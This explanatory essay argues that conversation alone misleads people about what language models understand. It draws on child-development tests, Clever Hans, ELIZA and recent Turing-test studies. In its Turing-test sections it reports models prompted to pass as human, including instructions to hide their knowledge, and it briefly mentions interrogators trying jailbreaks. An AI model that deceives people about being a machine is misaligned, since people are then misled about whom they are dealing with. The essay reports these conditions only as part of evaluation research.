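# Why conversation alone misleads about what a language model understands, and how tests from developmental psychology help

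## Why talk is weak evidence of understanding

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject in clear, confident prose, and many people who talk with one conclude that it understands the subject. This inference is called conversational extrapolation, which means concluding from a system's fluent answers that it has the capacities a person who talked that way would have. A capacity here means something a system can do in all the situations that the capacity's name covers. Someone with the capacity to add, for example, can add numbers they have never seen together, whether they are counting apples or euros.

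Developmental psychologists, who study how thinking changes from infancy onward, do not rely on conversation alone to judge what a child understands. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) write in *Comparing Machines and Children* that "we could not accurately judge a child's cognitive capacities simply through conversation." They add that people often judge language models this way. The group, from UC Berkeley and Google, gave twelve classic child development experiments to LaMDA, a Google model of the time. LaMDA did best on questions about helping and worst on questions about cause and effect.

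The argument is about evidence, so it doesn't settle what any particular model understands. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, likewise took no position on whether models had any cognitive capacity when he set out ground rules for testing them in a Twitter thread (Frank, 2023). He objected that many of the tests behind claims about such capacities were "deeply flawed."

### What a model learns from text

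Training starts with text, most of it from the web. As *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes, the model receives a run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's many internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this across the whole collection. Developers often add a second round of training for particular uses, in which people rate the model's answers. Kosoy and colleagues worry that this second round may simply remove the wrong answers that would have revealed a missing capacity.

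A person who tells you that the toy behind the curtain is still there is drawing on years of experience with toys and curtains, whereas a language model was trained to get the sentence itself right. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) therefore call such models "efficient imitation engines," a technology for passing on what people have already written. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that understanding the models' strengths and limits requires considering what they were trained to do, which was to predict the next word in Internet text.

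A good explanation is stronger evidence of understanding when speakers who understand the subject give one much more often than speakers who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 people who understand tides can explain them well, but only 3 in 100 of those who don't can. A good explanation then multiplies the odds that a person understands tides by 30. Now suppose that 90 in 100 models that understand tides would explain them well, but so would 60 in 100 models that don't, because their training text contained thousands of explanations of tides. A good explanation from a model would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. A large part of the problem is that nobody knows the true figures for a given model and subject.

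People draw on what they know and want when they talk, so listeners learn to infer a speaker's thoughts from their words. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this habit works well among people but misleads us when we apply it to language models. They call this error the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and note that people made it in the 1960s with Eliza, a very basic chatbot. Even in humans, the ability to think can survive the loss of language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all language to a stroke or a degenerative disease, can still play chess and do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues also describe the reverse fallacy of concluding that a model must be a poor model of language because it reasons poorly.

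Training on text might still produce understanding, because the best way to predict the next line of an explanation may be to grasp what it explains. Mahowald and colleagues partly agree. They note that people convey a great deal of everyday and scientific knowledge through language, so a system can learn it from language. Knowing how a model is trained therefore doesn't settle whether it understands tides, and fluent talk about tides is consistent with either answer.

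Exams also infer understanding from a few answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works for students because people misunderstand things in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will reveal the mistake.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats each way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f\**, and the set of functions that people hold is *F*ₕ. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that only *f\**, of all the functions in *F*ₕ, answers correctly. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept, but a model that misunderstands it in a way no person would can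 also answer every question correctly.

The paper tested this by asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed on 40 percent of requests to produce an example and 40 percent of requests to edit one. The reported failure rate on yes-or-no classification is 55 percent, but that scale sets random guessing at 100, so the models got roughly 28 percent of those answers wrong. I trust the reasoning more than the numbers, because newer models have replaced these seven and the paper offers examples, not a measured human score, to support its claim that people would not fail this way.

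### Reciting numbers and knowing them

An association is a learned link between things that occur together. It can produce a right answer even if the learner doesn't understand the relation the question asks about. A concept also supports right answers in new cases, including those where familiar associations are missing or misleading.

A three-year-old may recite "one" to "ten" while touching ten blocks in a row, one word to each block. But when a researcher sets out a bowl of 15 plastic apples and asks the child to give three to a puppet, the same child may hand over a fistful. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015), in *How Counting Leads to Children's First Representations of Exact, Large Numbers*, report that many two- to four-year-olds who count a row of ten without error fail this "give me N" (Give-N) test, even after a hint to count the apples and check. These children have learned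 the order of the number words and that each object gets one word, but they don't yet know that the last word gives the size of the whole set.

Children learn the meanings of number words slowly. They first learn what "one" means, then "two," then "three" and sometimes "four," each typically after a delay, and only then understand how counting gives the meanings of the other number words. In the fairly privileged families that most studies draw on, children reach that last step between 34 and 51 months of age.

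The children's mistakes suggest that they don't know the numbers, rather than that they know them and slip while counting or estimating. Sarnecka and a colleague pooled about 4,500 Give-N trials from 280 children and found that the size of a wrong handful was unrelated to the number requested. Someone trying to count out ten will land on nine or eleven more often than on five. Also, when asked for four, children who reliably gave one, two and three were much more likely to hand over five than three. A miscount should go either way, but a child who knows what "three" means and is guessing at "four" will guess high.

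Another objection is that Give-N is too hard, because the child has to remember the number, pick out objects and stop in time. Psychologists would call this a gap between performance, what a child does on the test, and competence, what the child can do when nothing irrelevant gets in the way. In *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, Mathieu Le Corre and colleagues tested this objection by giving two-, three- and four-year-olds both easy and hard counting tasks. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones.

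Give-N also has weaknesses. Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025), in *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, reviewed 210 studies with more than 15,000 children and found that researchers run and score it in different ways. Some credit a child with understanding counting after correct answers up to four, while others require six or ten. Small changes in procedure, such as leaving out the follow-up question, can move a child to a different level. The level assigned to an individual child is therefore less certain than the broad gap between reciting number words and knowing what they mean, which has turned up in many languages.

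### When the answer hides what a child knows

Conversation can also make children seem less capable than they are. The best-known test suspected of doing this comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A researcher shows a child two identical glasses of juice and asks whether they hold the same amount. After the child agrees that they do, the researcher pours the juice from one glass into a taller, thinner one and asks again. Younger children tend to say that the amounts now differ. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand conservation, his term for the fact that pouring leaves the quantity unchanged.

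Adults often repeat a question when they dislike the first answer. A parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?" a second time usually isn't seeking information. A child who knows that the juice is the same might take the repeated question as a hint to change the answer.

Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, tested this on 104 first-graders in a suburb of Belgrade. Besides the standard task, they ran a version in which the researcher poured the juice into a glass of the same shape, so nothing looked different afterward. Fifty-eight of the children still changed their answer, which is hard to attribute to the look of the glass.

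The repeated question can't fully explain why children fail the standard task, though. If it did, the children who gave way to it in the altered version should have failed the standard task too, but 11 of the 58 passed. Results on the two tasks were also linked only when the altered one came first. Earlier experiments that asked the question just once disagreed on whether this helped children. Piaget may well have been right about many of the children, but his task could not distinguish a child who misunderstood what happened to the juice from one who was trying to please an adult.

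Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test score reflects the capacity, or construct, that the test is meant to measure (here, the understanding of quantity) and not something else. Research on animals has had the same problem. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe how researchers in early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs failed to find a reward after an experimenter had moved it inside a container. Later work showed that the container had distracted them. Voudouris and colleagues want AI researchers to guard against missing a capacity that a system has as much as against crediting it with one it lacks.

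### Clever Hans

The standard warning against giving too much credit for understanding is the case of Hans, a stallion that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed to add, read numerals, tell the time and name musical notes. According to FutureLearn, an official commission that investigated in 1904 included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer, several schoolteachers and a circus manager, and it found no trickery. The commission was right that von Osten wasn't cheating, and Hans often answered correctly for other people too.

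Oskar Pfungst, the young psychologist who took over the case, began by testing whether the horse needed the questioner to know the answer. He reports in *Clever Hans* that when the questioner could see the numeral on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98 percent of 42 trials. When nobody present could see it, Hans was correct in 8 percent of 49 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the men repeated the same problems knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

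The answers were therefore coming from the questioner, and Pfungst next tried to find out how. He fitted the horse with large blinders and stood to one side. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials where he could see Pfungst, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. Distress from the blinders can't explain the difference, because Hans wore them in both sets of trials.

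An earlier attempt shows how easily the experiment could have gone wrong. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans was right in 72 percent of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

Pfungst spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could then make the horse succeed or fail by giving or withholding the movement himself. Hans had an impressive skill for reading people's movements rather than for arithmetic, and more correct answers would not have revealed the difference as long as the questioner knew the answer.

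### What the method asks for

In a short essay, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argued that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers find out what abstractions lie behind the models' behavior. In his thread, he asked for at least dozens of test items and dozens of generated answers, a range of prompts, a control condition, and an argument that the task measures the capacity in question. Replies to the thread led him to add that the items should be absent from the training data and that researchers should vary settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He pointed out that it would be odd to stop one person in the street, ask a single question about graph coloring, and announce what people in general can compute.

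Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up Frank's comparison of children to an alien intelligence in a 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, offers researchers six principles. They should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines. They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for alternative explanations. They should also vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, distinguish performance from competence, and study failures, including experiments that don't come out as hoped.

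Put together, the demands on a test come to this:

- a stated construct, with reasons to think the task measures it
- novel items, whose names, objects or words the system cannot have memorized with the answer
- control conditions, which keep everything the same except the one thing under test
- many items, and many repetitions of each
- low task demands, so that memory, format or instructions don't cause the failure
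- analysis of errors, since wrong answers often show how a system got its right ones

Following these rules doesn't guarantee a quick answer, even for skilled researchers. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill, helped by one character and pushed down by another. The babies mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference vanished. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppets may have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024, 17 years after the original experiment, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

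Tests built for children may not carry over to software. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, warns that human psychology tests rely on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. One concerns language. As van Dijk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models*, psychologists who test a child's reasoning usually measure the child's language and memory with separate tasks, so that they can account for them. Researchers can't separate out language this way in a model that deals only in text. This is a stronger objection to giving a model a children's test and converting its score to an age than to asking what else could have produced its answers. Asking that question about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, revealed that he was responding to people's unintentional cues.

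### The argument in steps

Here is the full argument against judging a language model's understanding by its talk. Only studies of models, or of the people who use them, can settle the steps marked "needs evidence."

1. Fluent talk is strong evidence of a capacity only if speakers who lack the capacity seldom talk that way.
2. Young children sometimes say the right words without the concept, and may sometimes have the concept and give the wrong answer. The counting studies support the first half well. The conservation studies support the second half less firmly.
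3. A language model can talk well about a subject while lacking the capacity that such talk would indicate in a person. Training on text makes this possible; whether it happens, and how often, is another matter. (Needs evidence.)
4. People nonetheless credit models with capacities on the strength of conversation or a few answers. (Needs evidence.)
5. From 1 and 3, conversation alone is weak evidence that a model has a capacity.
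6. Novel items and control conditions can separate answers that rest on a concept from answers that rest on an association, in models as in children. (Needs evidence.)
7. A model can also fail a test because of something the test demands besides the capacity, as Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue. (Needs evidence.)
8. So a claim that a model has or lacks a capacity should rest on tests that guard against both mistakes.

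The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the step most likely to change as models do. Mancoridis and colleagues found a gap between defining a concept and using it, which gives step 3 some support for the models they tested. If controlled tests showed that models that talk well about a subject can nearly always do what their talk implies, talk would be good evidence of understanding, at least for those models and that subject.

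## What judges rely on in a five-minute Turing test

The best-known proposal for judging a machine by its conversation is the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle the question with something like a Gallup poll on what the words mean. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, then says which is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, quote Turing's comparison of the game to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion."

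### Two chat windows

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released the first results in 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes. Across 1,023 games, the median length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

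The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Each language model received a prompt, or set of written instructions, before the conversation. The basic prompt included a statement that the model was in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, and some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

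The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Llama-3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
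| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 89 of 150 games, only marginally better than chance. Prolific participants chose Llama less often than in the five-minute games, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages with each witness as before and still couldn't reliably identify the human.

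The models had already done well in an easier version of the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people for games with only one witness, so the interrogator could not compare a model with a human in the same game. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time and ELIZA 22 percent. They recognized humans only 67 percent of the time. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes.

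### The same model with and without a persona

The table gives two results for GPT-4.5. Interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of games when it had the persona prompt and in 36 percent when it didn't. Like Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans, this comparison changes only one thing, since the model's training and the task were the same both times. Adding a paragraph about slang and shyness doubled how often GPT-4.5 passed as human, but it would not have doubled the model's understanding, so the interrogators' verdict is not a measure of understanding.

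The lowest scores in the table also make it hard to read the test as a measure of understanding. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o can explain tides and solve algebra problems and ELIZA rearranges the words that people type to it. Without its persona, even GPT-4.5 did not pass for human significantly more often than ELIZA in either group of participants.

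Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the claim that the models pass. They argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They add that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the other window about half the time. That defense is reasonable, and a model probably does need to hold a coherent conversation to get that far, but GPT-4.5 without a persona could do that too, and it usually lost. In UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

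### Small talk and typos

Interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61 percent of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50 percent they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. In 19 percent they asked whether the witness was human. Questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to matter, came up in only 12 percent. A game could include more than one kind of question.

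The reasons interrogators gave for their judgments were consistent with the questions they had asked. They most often cited the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the way the conversation flowed. Some wrote that they could "just tell."

The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak," a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these messages exposed the machine or whether better interrogators happened to send them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. A model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so the model can easily produce another.

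In the 2024 study, by contrast, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 percent of the time, which was better than most. Jones and Bergen used different models and a different form of the game, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a question that exposes one generation of models may not work on the next.

Lack of knowledge was one of the most accurate reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness to be human. One interrogator explained that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know." A machine could therefore fail the test by answering a hard question well. The 2024 prompt had instructed the models not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and math.

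Interrogators might fail to identify the machine because the text contains no clue to its source, or because they miss the clues it contains. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with 3,824 human judges. Each judge read a short story, for example about a lie or a misunderstanding, and then two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. All the answers were correct, so judges couldn't spot the machine by its failure to understand the story.

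A simple statistical model using 12 features of the writing, including length, punctuation and typos, distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98 percent accuracy and GPT-5's with 93 percent. Human judges did better than chance but found GPT-5 much harder to identify than GPT-4. They still treated long answers as a sign of a machine, although GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's. Even a judge who used the right clues would have learned only who wrote the answer, because typos and dense punctuation don't show whether the writer understood why a character lied.

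In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55 percent of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, did so in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89 percent. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in the wording, so it can find the human without estimating what either witness understands.

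The persona fooled both Claude and people. Claude's accuracy fell from 96 percent against witnesses without a persona to 59 percent against those with one, while the original interrogators' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 percent. GPTZero's accuracy stayed steady, but it was right only 59 percent of the time about ELIZA, whose wording is unlike a language model's. Claude recognized ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues caution that the best automated judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen such models' writing in training.

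### How ELIZA works

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted people to be less impressed by his own program, so in *ELIZA* (1966) he explained how it produced its replies.

ELIZA searches a typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword comes with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. Suppose someone types "It seems that you hate me." One template looks for "you" and, somewhere after it, "me." It splits the sentence into four parts:

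1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The matching rule discards the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you." The program needs no information about hatred to do this. If someone typed "It seems that you zorp me," the same rule would produce "What makes you think I zorp you."

When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA uses the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me," the word "everybody" outranks "I," so the reply is "Who in particular are you thinking of." Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word are very often thinking of someone specific. That insight was Weizenbaum's, and the program contained only the word's rank and a stock reply. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a noncommittal remark or returns to something the person typed earlier.

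Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. If you told a therapist about a long boat ride and the therapist replied, "Tell me about boats," you would assume there was a reason for the question, not that the therapist had never heard of boats. People credit such a partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation." The tendency to attribute understanding or other mental states to a simple chat program is now called the ELIZA effect.

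This effect may partly explain why interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23 percent of games, since some of them may have been gullible or inattentive. But when Jones and Bergen read the conversations, they found that many interrogators had chosen ELIZA because it didn't match their idea of an AI system. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." ELIZA has no concept of manners, so this interrogator read the rudeness into its replies, much as people talking to Weizenbaum's therapist supply the insight. The interrogator then reasoned sensibly from that perceived rudeness to the wrong answer.

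### Who is human and who understands

Jones and Bergen asked interrogators which witness was human, not which one understood more. The answers can differ. An interrogator could mistake GPT-4.5 for a student and still believe that chatbots understand nothing, while another could spot the machine because it explained chess too well. The 73 percent figure therefore shows neither that people overrate what models understand nor that GPT-4.5 lacked understanding.

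Jones and Bergen interpret the game as measuring how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of how people behave. This also explains how GPT-4.5 could beat actual people, which would make little sense if the game measured humanness directly. The human witnesses weren't told to play a slangy introvert, and they might have done better if they had been.

The games show that ordinary people are poor at telling humans from models through short conversations. A humanlike manner in such a conversation is therefore weak evidence of what a model understands.

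People also struggle to tell AI from humans when they work on a problem together instead of making small talk. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI teammates in three-member groups that chatted by text while they worked on creative, analytical or ethical tasks. Afterward, the 786 participants labeled AI teammates as AI 32 percent of the time and human teammates as AI 28 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversations contained strong clues to which teammates were AI, but participants relied instead on how fast, fluent and scripted a teammate seemed, which had little to do with whether that teammate was AI.

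These participants, too, were judging whether a speaker was a person or a machine. To learn whether people overrate a model's abilities, researchers have to ask them to predict its other answers and then check the predictions.

### The case for harder questions

In conversation, a questioner can invent new questions and follow up on weak answers, whereas a fixed test may be narrow and its answers may be in the training data. Jones and Bergen value the Turing test for this reason.

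Most interrogators made little use of their ability to ask follow-up questions. Rathi and colleagues compared students who questioned a single witness with students who only read the transcripts. The questioners were right 64 percent of the time and the readers 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up question doesn't help much if the first question was small talk.

More demanding interrogators might do better. The UC San Diego undergraduates asked more logic and math questions than the Prolific participants and were harder to fool. Those questions may not explain the difference, though, because the undergraduates were more accurate with nearly every strategy and could also check for a fellow student by asking about campus life. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges that ran from 1990 to 2020, no system was declared to have passed, but the contest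 ended before today's chatbots appeared. Jones and Bergen suggest trying conversations of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback.

The evidence that experience helps judges is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, and paid attention to punctuation and typos instead of length. They had no such advantage when asked to pick the human's answer. In Jones and Bergen's games, neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted accuracy.

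An expert on the subject may be better at finding out what a model understands than an expert at spotting machines. If a model has just explained tides well, an oceanographer could ask what would happen to the tides if the Earth had a second moon, or object to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. Questions like these are much harder to answer from a memorized explanation than "How do tides work?"

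If the model makes a mistake about the second moon, the oceanographer might suspect that it can repeat the usual account but can't work out how two pulls combine. But her wording may have been confusing, or the model might have answered correctly on another try. To find out, she could write several dozen questions about invented planets, pair each two-moon question with an otherwise identical one-moon version, and put every question to the model many times.

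## How people extrapolate from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people expect a model to get right, which Turing tests don't measure. They showed people a model's answer to one question, asked how likely the model was to get another question right, and compared the predictions with what models could do.

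Vafa and colleagues write *f* for a model and *x* for a question. Before seeing any answers, a person has a belief *b(x | f)*, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer *x* correctly. After seeing the model's answer to a different question, *x′*, the person updates this belief to *b(x | x′, f)*. The researchers call the rule for this update the "human generalization function." The effect of seeing that answer is the updated belief minus the original one.

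Someone who expects a model to answer a range of new questions correctly is crediting it with a capacity, whatever they think is going on inside it.

### How a better model can do worse

These expectations matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions in each area.

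| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, right answers | 100 | 100 |
| Single-variable calculus, right answers | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus, right answers | 0 | 100 |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 (arithmetic only) | 300 (everything) |
| Share of those answered correctly | 100% | 67% |

A user who tries Model A learns that it can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else. The same user sees Model B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, concludes that it is good at math, and gives it everything. Model B then answers a smaller share of the user's questions correctly, although it does at least as well as Model A in every area. This can happen even when Model B is better in every area. If Model A got 90, 10 and 10 out of 100 questions right in the three areas and Model B got 95, 15 and 95, the user would see Model A answer 90 percent correctly and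 Model B 68 percent.

In the original example, Model B still gives the user 200 right answers, twice as many as Model A, but it also gives 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with Model B only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it might in medicine. If the harm and the good are equal, the two models are equally useful. A user who knew about Model B's gap could avoid asking it single-variable questions and get 200 right answers with no mistakes.

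Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question the other does, unless the better model is perfect or the weaker one is always wrong. The proof uses a hypothetical, extreme user who gives the better model only a question it will miss, so it doesn't establish how often real users cause a reversal.

### What changes people's minds

For their survey, Vafa and colleagues drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks that researchers commonly use to test language models, in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. Participants from Prolific estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgments.

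Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs, so people don't take one good answer as proof that a model can do everything. Later rounds of the survey focused on pairs that were likely to change beliefs, so the full collection can't be used to estimate how often people extrapolate in daily life.

The changes in people's beliefs were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict them from the two questions and whether the model had answered correctly. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT would identify the pair that did 81 percent of the time. A formula based only on whether the answer was correct would do so 60 percent of the time, and guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

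Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer had a 46 percent chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32 percent for a right answer. A right answer to an easy question also tended to raise people's confidence about a hard one only a little, while a wrong answer to an easy question could lower it. One participant explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

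Some of these inferences were reasonable but mistaken. Participants saw Llama-2-70B, a Meta model, correctly work out which position a soccer player held after a series of swaps. They became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about a teammate, but it got that one wrong. Others saw it correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality. They became more confident that it could say whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong, but it answered incorrectly.

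To check whether people are simply bad at this kind of prediction, Vafa and colleagues ran a comparison using chemistry and logic questions. Some answers came from people and some from language models, and participants didn't know which were which. When participants felt confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often if it came from a person. Greater confidence also went with greater accuracy for human answers, but not clearly for the models' answers. Since participants didn't know the source, they presumably reasoned the same way about both, and that reasoning worked better for people. The comparison covered only two tasks and 585 pairs of questions. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap in a laboratory experiment where participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

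Vafa and colleagues also conclude that larger models can do worse when mistakes are more serious. They scored eight models on how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' answers, then increased the penalty for misplaced confidence. For a user who gives the model any question they are more than 50 percent confident it will answer correctly, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. For a user who requires 99 percent confidence, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 the worst, 0.379.

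That difference is very small. At the 99 percent setting, almost the entire score depends on questions the model gets wrong, so the figures imply that people would be about 62 percent confident on a question GPT-4 would miss and 61 percent on one Alpaca would miss. GPT-4 still ranked first at the 90 percent setting. The survey participants also never handed questions to a model. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate participants' beliefs and a formula to represent their choices. The calculus example explains how a better model could do worse when people decide which questions to give it, but these scores are only weak evidence that this happens.

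### Hard for people, hard for ChatGPT?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed a simple explanation for many of these expectations, which is that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They call this "human projection." In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI is

*λ* × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − *λ*) × (actual difficulty for the AI),

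where *λ* runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on human difficulty.

Judging students by the difficulty of the problems they miss works well. Suppose strong students miss an easy problem 1 percent of the time and weak students miss it 20 percent of the time. A miss multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 20. If strong students miss a hard problem 50 percent of the time and weak students miss it 90 percent of the time, a miss multiplies those odds by only 1.8, so a teacher is right to worry more about the easy mistake.

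To see whether people reason this way about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, to adults online and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. The adults got 67 percent right on average and ChatGPT got 82 percent. ChatGPT missed roughly one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, so how hard a problem was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

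Participants relied on a problem's difficulty to predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, even though difficulty was a poor guide. In an experiment with 911 people, who earned small bonuses for accurate predictions, the average participant gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest. They were too confident about the easy problems and not confident enough about the hard ones. Another 222 people predicted a random person's answers instead. They relied on difficulty about twice as heavily, and it was a good guide to how a person would do.

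Before seeing any of ChatGPT's math, participants expected it to get 80 percent of the problems right. The instructions had shown them ChatGPT writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle. These demonstrations may have raised their expectations, but everyone who made predictions about ChatGPT saw them, so the experiment can't show by how much.

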